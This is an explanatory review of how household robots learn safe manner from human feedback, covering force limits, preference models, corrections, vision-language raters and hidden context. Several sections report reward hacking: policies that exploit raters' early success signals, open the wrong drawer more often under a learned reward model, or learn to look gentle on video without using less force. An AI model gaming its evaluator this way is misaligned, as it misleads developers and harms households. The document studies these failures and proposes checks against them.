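A mistaken judgement can then make the robot too cautious, but it can't raise the force above the fixed limit. Similarly, E²-CARE's language model can add soft limits but can't remove hard ones. The drawback is that the fixed limit must be high enough for the most forceful legitimate task, such as opening a stiff oven door. Developers can set a separate limit for each skill, but they must then decide in advance which skills may involve touching people, and the robot must choose the right skill.

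Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere propose explicit rules for the AI, checks at several stages and training data about safety, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Barez, a co-author of their paper, gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Limits on the arm's force or speed therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A rule against pouring while a hand is near the mug could prevent the injury, but only if the robot recognises the kettle, the mug and the hand.

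## Teaching manner through human feedback

Safety limits leave a robot a wide choice of manner. It could open a door in 3 seconds or in 6 without breaking any of the limits described so far, and no formula determines which the residents would prefer. Most people couldn't express their preferences as numerical weights on time and force, but they can pick the better of two door openings, push the arm away from a laptop, or ask the robot to be more careful. Researchers have found ways for robots to learn from each kind of feedback.

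### From a choice to a reward

In the best-known method, a person watches the robot do the same chore in two ways, A and B, and picks one. The method assumes that each way has a certain reward, *R*, for that person, and that the chance of picking A depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The person picks A half the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

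Suppose opening A takes 3 seconds and pushes on the door with a peak of 40 newtons, while opening B takes 6 seconds with a peak of 15. A household that cares about both speed and force might have the reward

*R* = −0.3 × time − 0.02 × force

with time in seconds and force in newtons. A then scores −0.9 − 0.8 = −1.7, and B scores −1.8 − 0.3 = −2.1. The difference is 0.4, so people choose A about 60% of the time.

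In practice, developers have to infer the weights from people's choices. One pair of openings isn't enough, because a weight of 0.13 on time and none on force would also produce a difference of 0.4. To separate the effects of time and force, the developers need a pair that differs only in force, such as A and a 3-second opening with a peak of 15 newtons. With the household's real weights, people would choose the gentler opening 62% of the time. Telling a mild preference of 60% from a coin toss takes roughly 100 choices.

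The model also uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of its predictions. Comparisons can therefore rank a 40-newton opening against a 15-newton one, but they can't show that either is safe for a child's fingers. The limits from earlier sections have to stay in place whatever people prefer.

### Training the reward model and the policy

Real chores vary in far more than time and force, so developers usually train a neural network, the reward model, to work out *R* from a recording. Training minimises

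loss = −average of log P(the recording that the person chose)

When the network gives A a 60% chance of being picked, the loss for that pair is 0.51 if the person picks A and 0.92 if they pick B, so training changes the network more when they pick B. Once trained, the network is a reward model that can score any number of attempts that nobody has watched.

The policy then has to improve by that score. Reinforcement learning is one option, but the usual algorithm needs too many attempts for real robots, according to Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a known result about the best policy under such a penalty:

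new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(*R*/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the robot starts with openings A and B equally often and *β* is 1, it ends up choosing A 60% of the time, like the people who judged it. If *β* is 0.1, it chooses A 98% of the time. Strong training can therefore turn a mild majority preference into almost the only behaviour, and the 40% of choices that favoured the gentler opening hardly count.

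### Pushing the arm away from a bad path

A person standing next to the robot can correct it by hand. Under the impedance control described earlier, the arm yields to a push and then returns to its plan, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their robot gives a weight *θ* to each feature of a path, such as the height of a cup above the table, and learns as follows:

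1. It plans a path that maximises the weighted sum of the features.
2. When someone pushes the arm, it extends that push into a complete path that the person might have wanted.
3. It compares the features *Φ* of the two paths and adjusts the weights.
4. It replans the rest of the task with the new weights.

The adjustment has the form

*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* + *α* (*Φ*<sub>pushed</sub> − *Φ*<sub>planned</sub>)

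where *α* sets the speed of learning. If a push lowers the height feature from 0.8 to 0.5 and *α* is 1, the weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot carries the cup lower from then on. Because it has learned a weight rather than a path, it can apply the lesson at a second table too.

Ten people tried this with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. The robot started out tilting the cup, lifting it too high or moving it over a laptop. With learning, people pushed for less time and with less force than with plain impedance control. Their ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a 7-point scale, but they didn't find it more predictable. The researchers chose the right behaviour and demonstrated it beforehand, so the experiment shows that people can convey a preference by pushing, but not that their pushes reveal their own preferences. All ten participants had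 technical backgrounds.

A push usually changes several things at once. Someone who pulls the cup down may also tilt it, and the robot could conclude that they want it tilted. Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by updating only the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this cut the number of time steps that needed correction from 5.2 to 3.6.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests correcting a robot by moving objects instead of pushing the robot. The robot repeats the same motion while a person drags a laptop in virtual or augmented reality until the motion is acceptable. Because nothing else has changed, the laptop's position must explain the difference. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models learned from pushes that the laptop was the thing to avoid, but one learned it from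 edits to the scene. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so nobody knows yet whether residents would find this method natural.

Pushes can teach a robot about its path, height, tilt and speed, but much less about force, because a person can't make a gripper squeeze less by pushing it. The person also has to stand within reach of a moving arm, and the robot has to recognise that the push was deliberate. Lippi and colleagues' classifier often labelled accidental touches as deliberate, so a robot that learns from pushes could also learn from accidental bumps.

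### Spoken corrections

Speech takes little effort and can in principle cover any aspect of manner, including force. In PrioriTouch, the bed-bathing system from the previous section, someone might say that their stomach hurts a bit. The system translates this into a body part and a request for a small or large decrease or increase in force. Madan and colleagues expect most people to find this easier than naming a change in newtons. The arm retracts, and the system changes its limit for the abdomen. It then tries out new priorities among the contacts in a simulated copy of the scene before the arm resumes. The person feels the contact, so their feedback is about force itself, but they have to feel some discomfort before they can report it.

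What people say also depends on who or what passes their words on to the robot. Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026), in *Pack It My Way*, studied this in September with 12 participants and an arm that packed objects into a container. The robot first placed an object by itself. The participant then corrected the placement in one of two ways:

- Through a human expert. The participant raised an open palm to stop the robot and talked for as long as they liked, while the expert steered the arm remotely.
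- Through a voice agent. The participant gave one spoken instruction, and a program matched its keywords to a position.

Afterwards the researchers rearranged the other objects, and the robot applied the correction to the new layout.

People used significantly fewer words with the voice agent than with the human in two of the three tasks, and rarely gave it detailed instructions. This was partly due to the study's design, which limited the voice agent to one instruction and gave participants a card listing the permitted formats. Longer instructions didn't lead to significantly better packing. The human and the voice agent gave equivalent results (within 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1) for packing objects tightly or loosely and for grouping related ones. The study couldn't show equivalence for the task closest to manner, which was placing a soft object so that it protected a fragile one from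 a heavy one. Eight of the 12 participants found the human and the voice agent equally easy to use, but five considered the human more reliable and three the voice agent.

Both routes lost information about manner. The voice agent accepted phrases such as "3 cm from the fragile object" but had no command for putting something down slowly. A participant could ask the expert to do this, and the expert could do it, but the system stored only a direction and a distance from the final placement. The next time, the robot would put the object in the right place as roughly as before.

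### Adjustments people make anyway

People often correct a robot's work without meaning to teach it, for example by unstacking plates it had stacked. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents ICLHF, a method that learns from such changes as well as from direct instructions. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares the arrangement before and after the change and writes a sentence describing the person's apparent preference, such as wanting everything flat on the table. The system adds these sentences to the model's prompt for later tasks. When they no longer fit in the prompt, the model condenses them into more general ones.

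In simulated table-tidying with everyday objects, the sentences had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true preference, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was only 0.39 without the part of the prompt about learning preferences. That part helped much less when applying preferences to new scenes, where the score was 93 with it and 89 without it. The language model had probably already learned many ordinary preferences, as Li, Jiao and colleagues noticed in another experiment.

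This kind of feedback takes no extra effort from people, but it is ambiguous. Someone who moves a cup may be correcting the robot or may just want a drink. The feedback also reveals little about manner, since ICLHF's preferences concern only where objects end up. If a resident moves a glass back from the edge of the table, the robot can learn that the edge was the wrong place, but not that it put the glass down too hard. Other habits could be more informative, such as closing the bedroom door whenever the robot starts on the dishes, but the robot would have to connect that habit with its own noise.

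| Feedback | What it reveals about manner | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two recordings | An overall ranking, based on what the recordings show | Watching both, many times over |
| Pushing the arm | Path, height, tilt and speed | Physical effort within reach of a moving robot |
| Moving objects in the scene | Which object the robot should avoid | Several edits with special equipment |
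| Speaking | Anything the system can understand and store | A sentence, after noticing the problem |
| Everyday adjustments | Mostly where things belong | Nothing extra |

### Freeform Preference Learning: naming what to compare

A single choice between two recordings doesn't always show the reason for it. In the study *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations* (2026), ten people compared clips of successful robot movements and gave one answer on a scale from −100 to 100. The instructions told them to consider how reasonable, stable, safe and repeatable the behaviour was, and how useful it was as training data. Because one answer covered all these criteria, even a clear preference doesn't show whether safety influenced it.

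Torne and colleagues, at Stanford, presented an alternative in June 2026. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) lets people name what they are comparing and make a separate choice for each criterion. It works in a loop:

1. An annotator watches two complete recordings side by side and lists criteria such as speed, hygiene or damage. For each one, they pick the better recording or call it a tie.
2. A single reward model, built on a vision-language model, learns to score recordings on any criterion that someone puts into words.
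3. The reward model scores every recording in the dataset on a chosen set of criteria.
4. The policy, which starts from π0.5, learns to reproduce each recording when its instruction includes that recording's scores.
5. To get good behaviour, the operator puts high scores into the instruction. The robot makes new recordings, and the loop starts again.

The reward model adds up a score *g* for each point in the recording, based on the images up to that point, *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the criterion *c*:

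*R*(*c*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g*(*o*<sub>1</sub>…*o*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c*)

It learns from the same comparison loss as before, with one term for each criterion. In step 4, the policy trains on both good and bad recordings, each labeled with its scores, so an operator can later ask for a different mix of scores without retraining it.

The researchers tested FPL on four tasks using a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method. For the middle column of the table, annotators made one overall choice per pair and judged many more pairs to compensate.

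| Task | Copying demonstrations | One overall choice | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 34% | 75% |

The toast example shows why asking annotators for an overall choice worked so badly. In one recording, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators had no consistent way to decide which was better overall. With separate criteria, the spatula recording is better on hygiene and the gripper recording is better on handling, and the policy can learn from both.

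Separate criteria also let the policy combine qualities that never appeared together in the demonstrations. In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a nut being placed quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one. The FPL policy placed it on the right peg in about 253 time steps, while policies trained on overall choices took more than 390. A household robot might similarly learn speed from one set of recordings and care from another.

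The evidence on gentleness is weaker. Torne and colleagues observed that policies trained only on success often dropped the plates, and that FPL improved how the robot did the task as well as how often it finished. But on the real robot they measured success, not how hard the plates landed. In a simulated task where dropping an object counted as failure, FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and the version with one overall choice in 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. Annotators judged how carefully the robot set the table, but the example instruction for that policy lists only the placement of each item and the formality of the setting.

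It is also unclear how well people come up with useful criteria themselves, because the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for most of the real tasks. For the toast task, annotators chose their own and produced 41 different labels over 295 pairs of recordings. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall choice, because annotators gave several labels per viewing. Judging a pair on five labels still took about 2.7 times as long as making one overall choice.

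### What a rater can't see

An annotator who types "carefulness" can still judge it only from the video. In a silent video, 40 newtons on a door handle can look much the same as 15. Suppose the people in the door example care about force as much as before but can't see it. Their choices then depend only on time, so the rough opening's advantage in reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and they choose it 71% of the time instead of 60%. A reward model trained on those choices would give force no weight. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help, because they would all lack the same information.

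Some force is visible, as when a slammed door rebounds or a plate bounces, but the grip on a wine glass is not.

FPL's reward model receives even less visual information than the annotators do. Its input images are 128 pixels wide, and for the toast and table tasks it receives only every twentieth frame, so a brief impact would usually fall between frames.

Developers could show raters a graph of the force next to the video, play the sound, or attach a report of any damage. No published study appears to have tried showing raters the graph. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a reward model that uses camera images, the robot's movements and readings from a force sensor at its wrist. An expert annotator watched recordings of the robot peeling apples and potatoes, labelled the thickness of the peel every half-second, and gave each recording an overall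 score from 0 to 9. The reward model learned to predict these scores and ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly.

The annotator never judged the force directly, but its effect was visible in the peel, since a knife that presses too hard cuts too deep. After training with this reward, success rose from 3 in 5 attempts to 5 in 5 on apples, and from 4 in 5 to 5 in 5 on potatoes. The average quality score for apples went from 3.8 to 7.1. These samples are very small, but they suggest that people can teach a robot how hard to press if they can see the result, and that the reward model can then link the result to the force. Few household tasks show the effect of force so clearly. For example, a door handle looks the same after a hard push as after a gentle one.

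Another option is to score force separately:

*R* = *R*<sub>video</sub> − *w* × force

The robot measures the force, so people only need to decide how much it matters, which is the weight *w*. In the hand-designed force rewards described earlier, an engineer guessed this weight. To learn it from comparisons instead, developers would have to let raters perceive the force somehow, and a figure in newtons means little to most people. The sound of the door might work better, and raters could also use it to judge the noise. Damage reports are easy to understand, but a reasonably careful robot would get too few of them to learn much.

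VidForce could estimate force from the video in old recordings of doors and drawers that lack force measurements. Mohiuddin and colleagues found average errors small enough to distinguish 40 newtons from 15, but not 15 from 12.

### Vision-language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use vision-language models instead. Like people, these models can't detect how much force a robot uses, and they also make mistakes that a person would catch. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave a robot full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel while the monkey was still in the air, and only 2 out of 5 for correctly opening a drawer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that scores can also change with the wording of the instruction, even when the movement is the same.

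*SOLE-R1* (2026) studied robots learning from such scores. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 gave the scores, robots mostly failed by finding behaviour that raised the score without completing the task. Every model tested missed brief events, which is especially bad for judging manner because a slam, a knock or a slip lasts a fraction of a second.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained for nut assembly using only a vision-language model's judgements never learned the task. The model often signalled success too early, and the policy exploited those errors. A developer would notice that failure, but Luo and colleagues describe one that is harder to spot, in which the robot gets better at its task and worse at something else.

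They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that judges eight frames of each attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points. But the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points. When the same training used the simulator's own record of which drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong drawers hardly increased. The results on a real arm, with 120 attempts per policy, were similar:

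| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In earlier comparisons of one success with one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, which made it look trustworthy. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

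The formula for *β* explains the result. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored much better than failing to open one, so training replaced failed attempts with ones that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one.

### Policies that learn to look gentle

Luo and colleagues studied wrong objects rather than rough handling, but the same formula applies to a slammed door. Suppose a robot opens a door gently in 20% of attempts, slams it open in 20% and fails in 60%. A rater who can't tell a slam from a gentle opening scores both 1 and a failure 0. With a *β* of 0.5, training raises gentle openings and slams to 42% each. The developer sees the success rate rise from 40% to 83%, but the household hears about twice as many slams. If the rater also likes speed and scores slams 1.2, slams rise to 51% and gentle openings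 only to 35%.

Asking the rater to score gentleness solves this only if the rater can see it. A policy trained on such scores would learn whatever looks careful on video, such as a slow approach and a steady hand. A tighter grip also keeps an object steadier, and in the Tabero experiments the firm grip failed less often than the gentle one. A video rater could therefore reward a robot for squeezing harder. The robot wouldn't need to intend to deceive, because training favours whatever scores well.

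Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. Developers sort the starting policy's attempts by outcome and see whether an unwanted outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check correctly predicted what training would do in all nine of their studies. To apply it to slammed doors, developers would first need a force sensor or microphone to identify the slams. The paper's repair for wrong-drawer errors is less useful here. It rescores each attempt on images in which every object the instruction doesn't name is back in its original place, but the instruction does name the slammed door.

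Nobody appears to have tested directly whether robots trained on human feedback learn to look gentle without using less force. A developer could test this by training a policy on video ratings of gentleness while recording forces that the rater never sees. If the ratings rose and the forces didn't fall, the policy would have learned only to look gentle.

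## Making learned preferences depend on the situation

Even a rater who could sense exactly how much force a robot used would judge the same door opening differently if a child were asleep nearby. A reward model can't make that distinction if its training data don't record whether a child was there. Training instead averages ratings from quiet nights and busy afternoons, and the learned preference may suit neither.

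### One reward for two situations

In the door example, the household's reward was −0.3 × time − *w* × force, with *w* = 0.02. People chose opening A (3 seconds, 40 newtons) over opening B (6 seconds, 15 newtons) about 60% of the time. Now suppose a child is asleep in the next room and the household cares three times as much about each newton, because hard pushes make more noise. With *w* = 0.06, A scores −3.3 and B scores −2.7, and people choose A only 35% of the time.

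If half the comparisons come from each situation and nobody records which, A wins about 48% of them. The reward model fits this with a *w* of about 0.04, which gives the two openings nearly equal rewards. That is wrong in both situations, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it, because A would still win about 48% of them.

A policy trained on the pooled reward may behave even less sensibly. With the *β* of 0.1 used earlier, it chooses A 28% of the time, whether or not the child is asleep. With the right reward for each situation, it would choose A 98% of the time when nobody is asleep and less than 1% when the child is. If only one comparison in ten involved a sleeping child, the pooled policy would choose A 95% of the time, even when the child is asleep.

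Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem in general. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input. They prove that, with enough data, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a measure borrowed from voting theory:

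BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*b*</sub> P(*a* preferred to *b*)

Here *n* is the number of options, the sum runs over all of them, and P is an average over the hidden contexts. The Borda count measures how often an option wins, but not by how much.

That is dangerous when harm is rare but serious. Suppose opening a door quickly is worth 1 point more than opening it slowly when nobody is behind it, and 50 points less when a toddler is. If the toddler is there in 5% of comparisons, opening quickly is worse by 1.55 points on average. It still wins 95% of the comparisons, so the learned reward ranks it higher.

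A partial remedy is for the model to estimate a range of scores for each option. A wide range suggests to the developer that a relevant fact may be missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbots and found that raters had judged by two different standards. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that such a model still does not track which judgements came from the same person. It might detect disagreement about the door, but not that the resident who works nights always prefers the quiet opening.

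### Calibrated features

A robot that learned a separate reward for every situation would need new judgements whenever a stove heated up or somebody filled a cup. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that people's priorities often stay the same through such changes. Someone who values safety values it just as much when the stove is cold, but the robot's distance from the stove no longer affects safety. Their method therefore learns how a person trades features off separately from how context changes each feature's importance.

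A feature *φ*<sub>*i*</sub>, such as distance from the stove, is a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network converts it into a calibrated feature *φ*′<sub>*i*</sub>, taking into account the rest of the scene *s*. The reward is a weighted sum:

*R*(*s*) = Σ *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> *φ*′<sub>*i*</sub>(*φ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*), *s*)

When the stove is off, the network should give every distance the same value, so that distance has no effect on the robot's choice. When the stove is hot, it should score positions close to the stove much worse. The person's weights *θ* stay the same in both cases.

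In the door example, a sleeping child would triple the force feature, while the household's weight would stay at 0.02. The same tripling could be applied to another household with a weight of 0.01. That household would choose A in 66% of comparisons normally and in 54% when a child was asleep.

To train the network, the robot shows someone two scenes and asks which one better respects a single feature. For example, a full mug held close to a laptop respects "distance from the laptop" less than an empty mug in the same place. The person can also answer that the scenes are equal, which teaches the network what to ignore. The person then answers a few questions about which scene they prefer overall, and those answers set the weight of each feature.

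The researchers first tested this with simulated people and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The rival method used the same number of answers in its initial training, but it had to learn the effects of context from general preferences. The table shows how often each learned reward ranked two new scenes correctly when context affected all three features.

| Object carried | 5 preference questions: calibrated, rival | 10 preference questions: calibrated, rival |
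|---|---|---|
| Block | 81%, 74% | 85%, 77% |
| Cup | 81%, 71% | 82%, 73% |
| Utensil | 79%, 75% | 82%, 78% |

When context affected only one feature, the calibrated method led by as much as 15 percentage points, though it had the advantage of being given the identity of that feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth as many preference questions for the same accuracy. That figure excludes the initial training, which takes about 100 answers per feature. The robot can reuse those answers when someone's priorities change, so the method is most worthwhile in a home with many chores.

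### Twelve people's rules for knives and stoves

In the user study, 12 people aged 22 to 65 taught their own rules to a simulated robot that held a spoon, a spatula, a fork or a knife. They answered 100 questions about its distance from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. Then they rated how well each version of the learned feature matched their wishes, without knowing how many answers it was based on. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average rating was 12.3 for the uncalibrated feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Most of the benefit came from the first 50 answers, which take about five minutes. Participants rated coloured maps of good and bad hand positions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked the robot's movements.

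The participants wrote down their rules before answering. For utensils, six of the 12 gave some version of "the sharper, the further away", and the other six gave five different variations. One wanted a personal zone that no utensil could enter, with a larger zone for sharper ones. Another didn't mind where the spoon and spatula went, but wanted the fork and knife kept beyond a certain distance, past which their position didn't matter. A robot that carried a spoon right past someone's shoulder would annoy the first of these people but not the second.

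Seven participants wanted the robot's hand to stay further from the stove as the stove got hotter. One wanted the hand at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on at all. Another wanted a fixed circle around the stove, whatever the robot was holding. A third wanted more distance with more heat, except when the robot held a spatula, presumably because it has to reach the pan to cook. The researchers had asked only about the effect of heat, but this person's rule also depended on the tool.

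Common rules could therefore serve as defaults, but they would leave about half of these participants with something they hadn't asked for. The method also needs predefined features, and the study included none for force or noise. In the simulations, the network often failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter at all when the stove is off. The researchers attribute this to random questions that missed important cases.

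### LIBERO-PeRM: stated and implied preferences

People don't always state a preference directly. Someone may mention that a mug has just come out of the microwave and expect the robot to pick it up by the handle. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs adapt to such remarks. The benchmark adds preferences to LIBERO's simulated tasks and scores them separately from the tasks.

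It contains 37 preferences. Eight are about motion, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove, and 14 are about skills, such as picking something up by its handle. The other 15 are about the choice of object or place, such as preferring dairy products. None are about force or noise. Each run receives a preference score of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, which counts only if the robot also completes the task.

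Without special training, the policies mostly ignored preferences, even when the instruction stated them outright. π0.5 did best, with an average preference score of 38%, compared with 5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2% for SmolVLA. On skill preferences, π0.5 completed every task but had a preference score of only 25%.

Training on demonstrations of the preferences helped a great deal. The contextual prompts in the table below put the preference into the surrounding language instead of stating it separately.

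| Training of π0.5 | Stated preference: task success, preference score | Contextual prompt: task success, preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67%, 38% | No published score |
| Demonstrations of preferences | 85%, 82% | 44%, 43% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary demonstrations | 85%, 84% | 73%, 70% |

The mixed training lowered the score for stated motion preferences, which matter for manner, from 85% to 66%. The policy trained only on preference demonstrations fell from 82% to 28% when the layout was unfamiliar, even though the tasks and preferences stayed the same.

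The scores for contextual prompts don't show how well the policies handle implied preferences, because the benchmark gives one score for both the prompts that keep the key words of the preference and those that only imply it. A policy might do well when "speed up" appears in a longer sentence but badly on the remark about the microwave.

Li, Tang and colleagues add that success on these prompts doesn't show that a robot can work out a particular user's unobserved preferences. The researchers chose one right answer for each prompt in advance. In a home, the same hint can call for opposite behaviour. A robot that puts a hot mug on a plate should hold it by the handle, but one that hands the mug to a person should leave the handle free.

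### Collecting judgements together with their context

A learned reward can depend on the situation only if its training data also vary with the situation. Five design choices could help, but researchers have tested only some of them, and none for moderating how much force a robot uses.

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record the context with every judgement | A real wheeled robot adapted its speed and distance; no test on force |
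| Vary one fact at a time | Matched demonstrations helped in simulation; no test with human judgements of manner |
| Ask people for their reasons | Worked in simulation with computer-generated reasons |
| Seek out rare but serious cases | A proposal |
| Ask the owner when unsure | Worked on a real arm for where to put things; no test on manner |

A developer could store who was asleep, where they were and what time it was with each comparison of door openings. Raters need these facts too, because they can't tell from a clip that a child is asleep behind the door.

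In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a system for Toyota's HSR robot that adjusts learned preferences to the situation. A vision-language model describes the room, the lighting, the objects and whether people are present. When a user comments on the robot's behaviour, a language model turns the comment into a written rule and labels it with the context where it applies. Another language model then finds the rules that fit the current scene and converts them into weights for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. The robot's policy can follow any combination of weights without retraining, and residents can read and edit the rules.

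In a home kitchen, a request to stay away from people increased the robot's average distance from them from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. In an office, a request to slow down near people reduced its speed from 0.23 to 0.09 metres per second. Each figure is an average of five runs. But the weights didn't always have the effect their names suggest. When the researchers asked for the most efficient route through the kitchen, the path became 9% shorter, but the robot drove so slowly that it took more than twice as long.

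The robot also adapts slowly, taking an average of 9.6 seconds to describe the scene and another 3.3 to choose the weights. At its normal speed in the kitchen, it covers about 3 metres in that time, nearly the whole test route. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the robot may behave unexpectedly if the model misses a person or detects one who isn't there. A sleeping child is even harder to detect, because a hallway camera can't see through the bedroom door. The robot would need a baby monitor, a schedule or a message from a parent.

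**Varying one fact at a time.** Ten yes-or-no facts about a home produce 1,024 possible situations, too many to test separately. Developers could instead show people the same two openings twice, changing only whether the child is asleep. If the share who choose opening A falls from 60% to 35% when the child is asleep, the sleeping child must be the reason. About 60 judgements in each situation would give an 80% chance of detecting a change that large.

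The closest test is in LIBERO-PeRM, which added demonstrations of the same tasks in the same layouts without any preference. This improved learning, probably because it helped the policy separate the effects of the preference and the room. But changing one fact at a time can miss combinations. For example, a robot should open a door slowly when a child is asleep, but fast if there is also smoke in the hallway.

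**Asking for reasons.** Facts that usually occur together can mislead a reward model. If the child is asleep only in the night-time recordings, the model may learn to be gentle in the dark and then wake the child from an afternoon nap. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, reduce this problem by adding a short reason to each choice. Their method represents the recording and the reason as lists of numbers, *φ* and *ψ*, and takes the part of the recording that lies in the direction of the reason:

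*φ*<sub>reason</sub> = (*φ* · *ψ* / |*ψ*|²) *ψ*

Training then pushes the model to explain the person's choice with this part and not with the rest of the recording.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. When the researchers swapped the colours, a model that learned from images without reasons was right only 17% of the time, so it had learned to prefer red. Adding "the cube is larger" as a reason raised this to 71%. In a version without camera images, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%. A program supplied all the choices and reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

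**Covering rare but serious cases.** If a toddler is behind the door in 1 of every 1,000 openings, 2,000 ordinary recordings will contain only about two examples. Developers could simulate more and ask people to judge those directly. Developers would have to label the simulated examples, because unlabelled ones would distort the reward for ordinary openings.

### Asking when unsure

A robot can also resolve doubt by asking. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. *MIGU* (2026) compares the expected value of asking with that of acting on the most likely interpretation.

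In the door example, choosing A when the child is asleep loses 0.6 points of reward, and choosing B when nobody is asleep loses 0.4. A question is most useful when the robot puts the chance of a sleeping child at 40%, because the two openings then have the same expected loss, 0.24 points. A perfect answer would save those 0.24 points, which equal only 0.8 seconds of delay at the household's rate of 0.3 points per second. The robot should therefore open the door gently without asking. A question with a lasting answer, such as whether to open doors quietly after eight in the evening, is a better use of someone's attention. If the interruption is as bad as a 5-second delay, the answer makes up for it after seven such openings. The robot should send the question to a phone, since asking aloud could wake the child.

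To know when it is unsure, a robot needs probabilities it can trust, and vision-language models are often overconfident. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, correct for this with a method called conformal prediction:

1. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each.
2. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and estimates how likely each one is to be what the person wants. "None of these" is also an option.
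3. The robot keeps every option above a cut-off. The researchers set this cut-off using 80 example tasks with known answers, so that the robot keeps all the right options at least 85% of the time.
4. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of these" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction.

In tests on a real arm, some instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin" when one bin was for clean cups and another for dirty ones. Asking calibrated questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a similar system without them. In the cup task, a person had to steer for 6% of an average run, compared with 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered a request for help.

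The 85% guarantee holds only if the home resembles the example tasks, and every error counts equally toward it, including a cup in the wrong bin. At that rate, a robot doing 20 chores a day could miss a right option in up to three. Yuan and colleagues tested only questions about where things should go. To ask about manner, the system would have to describe openings A and B differently, but predicted video shows little of the difference in force between them.

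Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) warn in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that people may give wrong or uncertain answers to awkwardly worded questions, and that these answers then lead to more questions.

### When people at home disagree

Suppose one resident's weight on force is 0.02 and another's is 0.06. The average is 0.04, the same figure as when the data mixed two situations, but here it may be a fair compromise if the noise affects both people. If only one of them is home, the robot should use that person's weight. It therefore has to record whose judgement it learned from and who is affected now.

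Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the resident with a weight of 0.06 claims 0.10, the average becomes 0.06, which is what that person wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary preference learning gives raters a similar incentive to misreport. A robot might reduce the problem by letting residents agree on explicit rules, such as quiet hours, but nobody has tested this.

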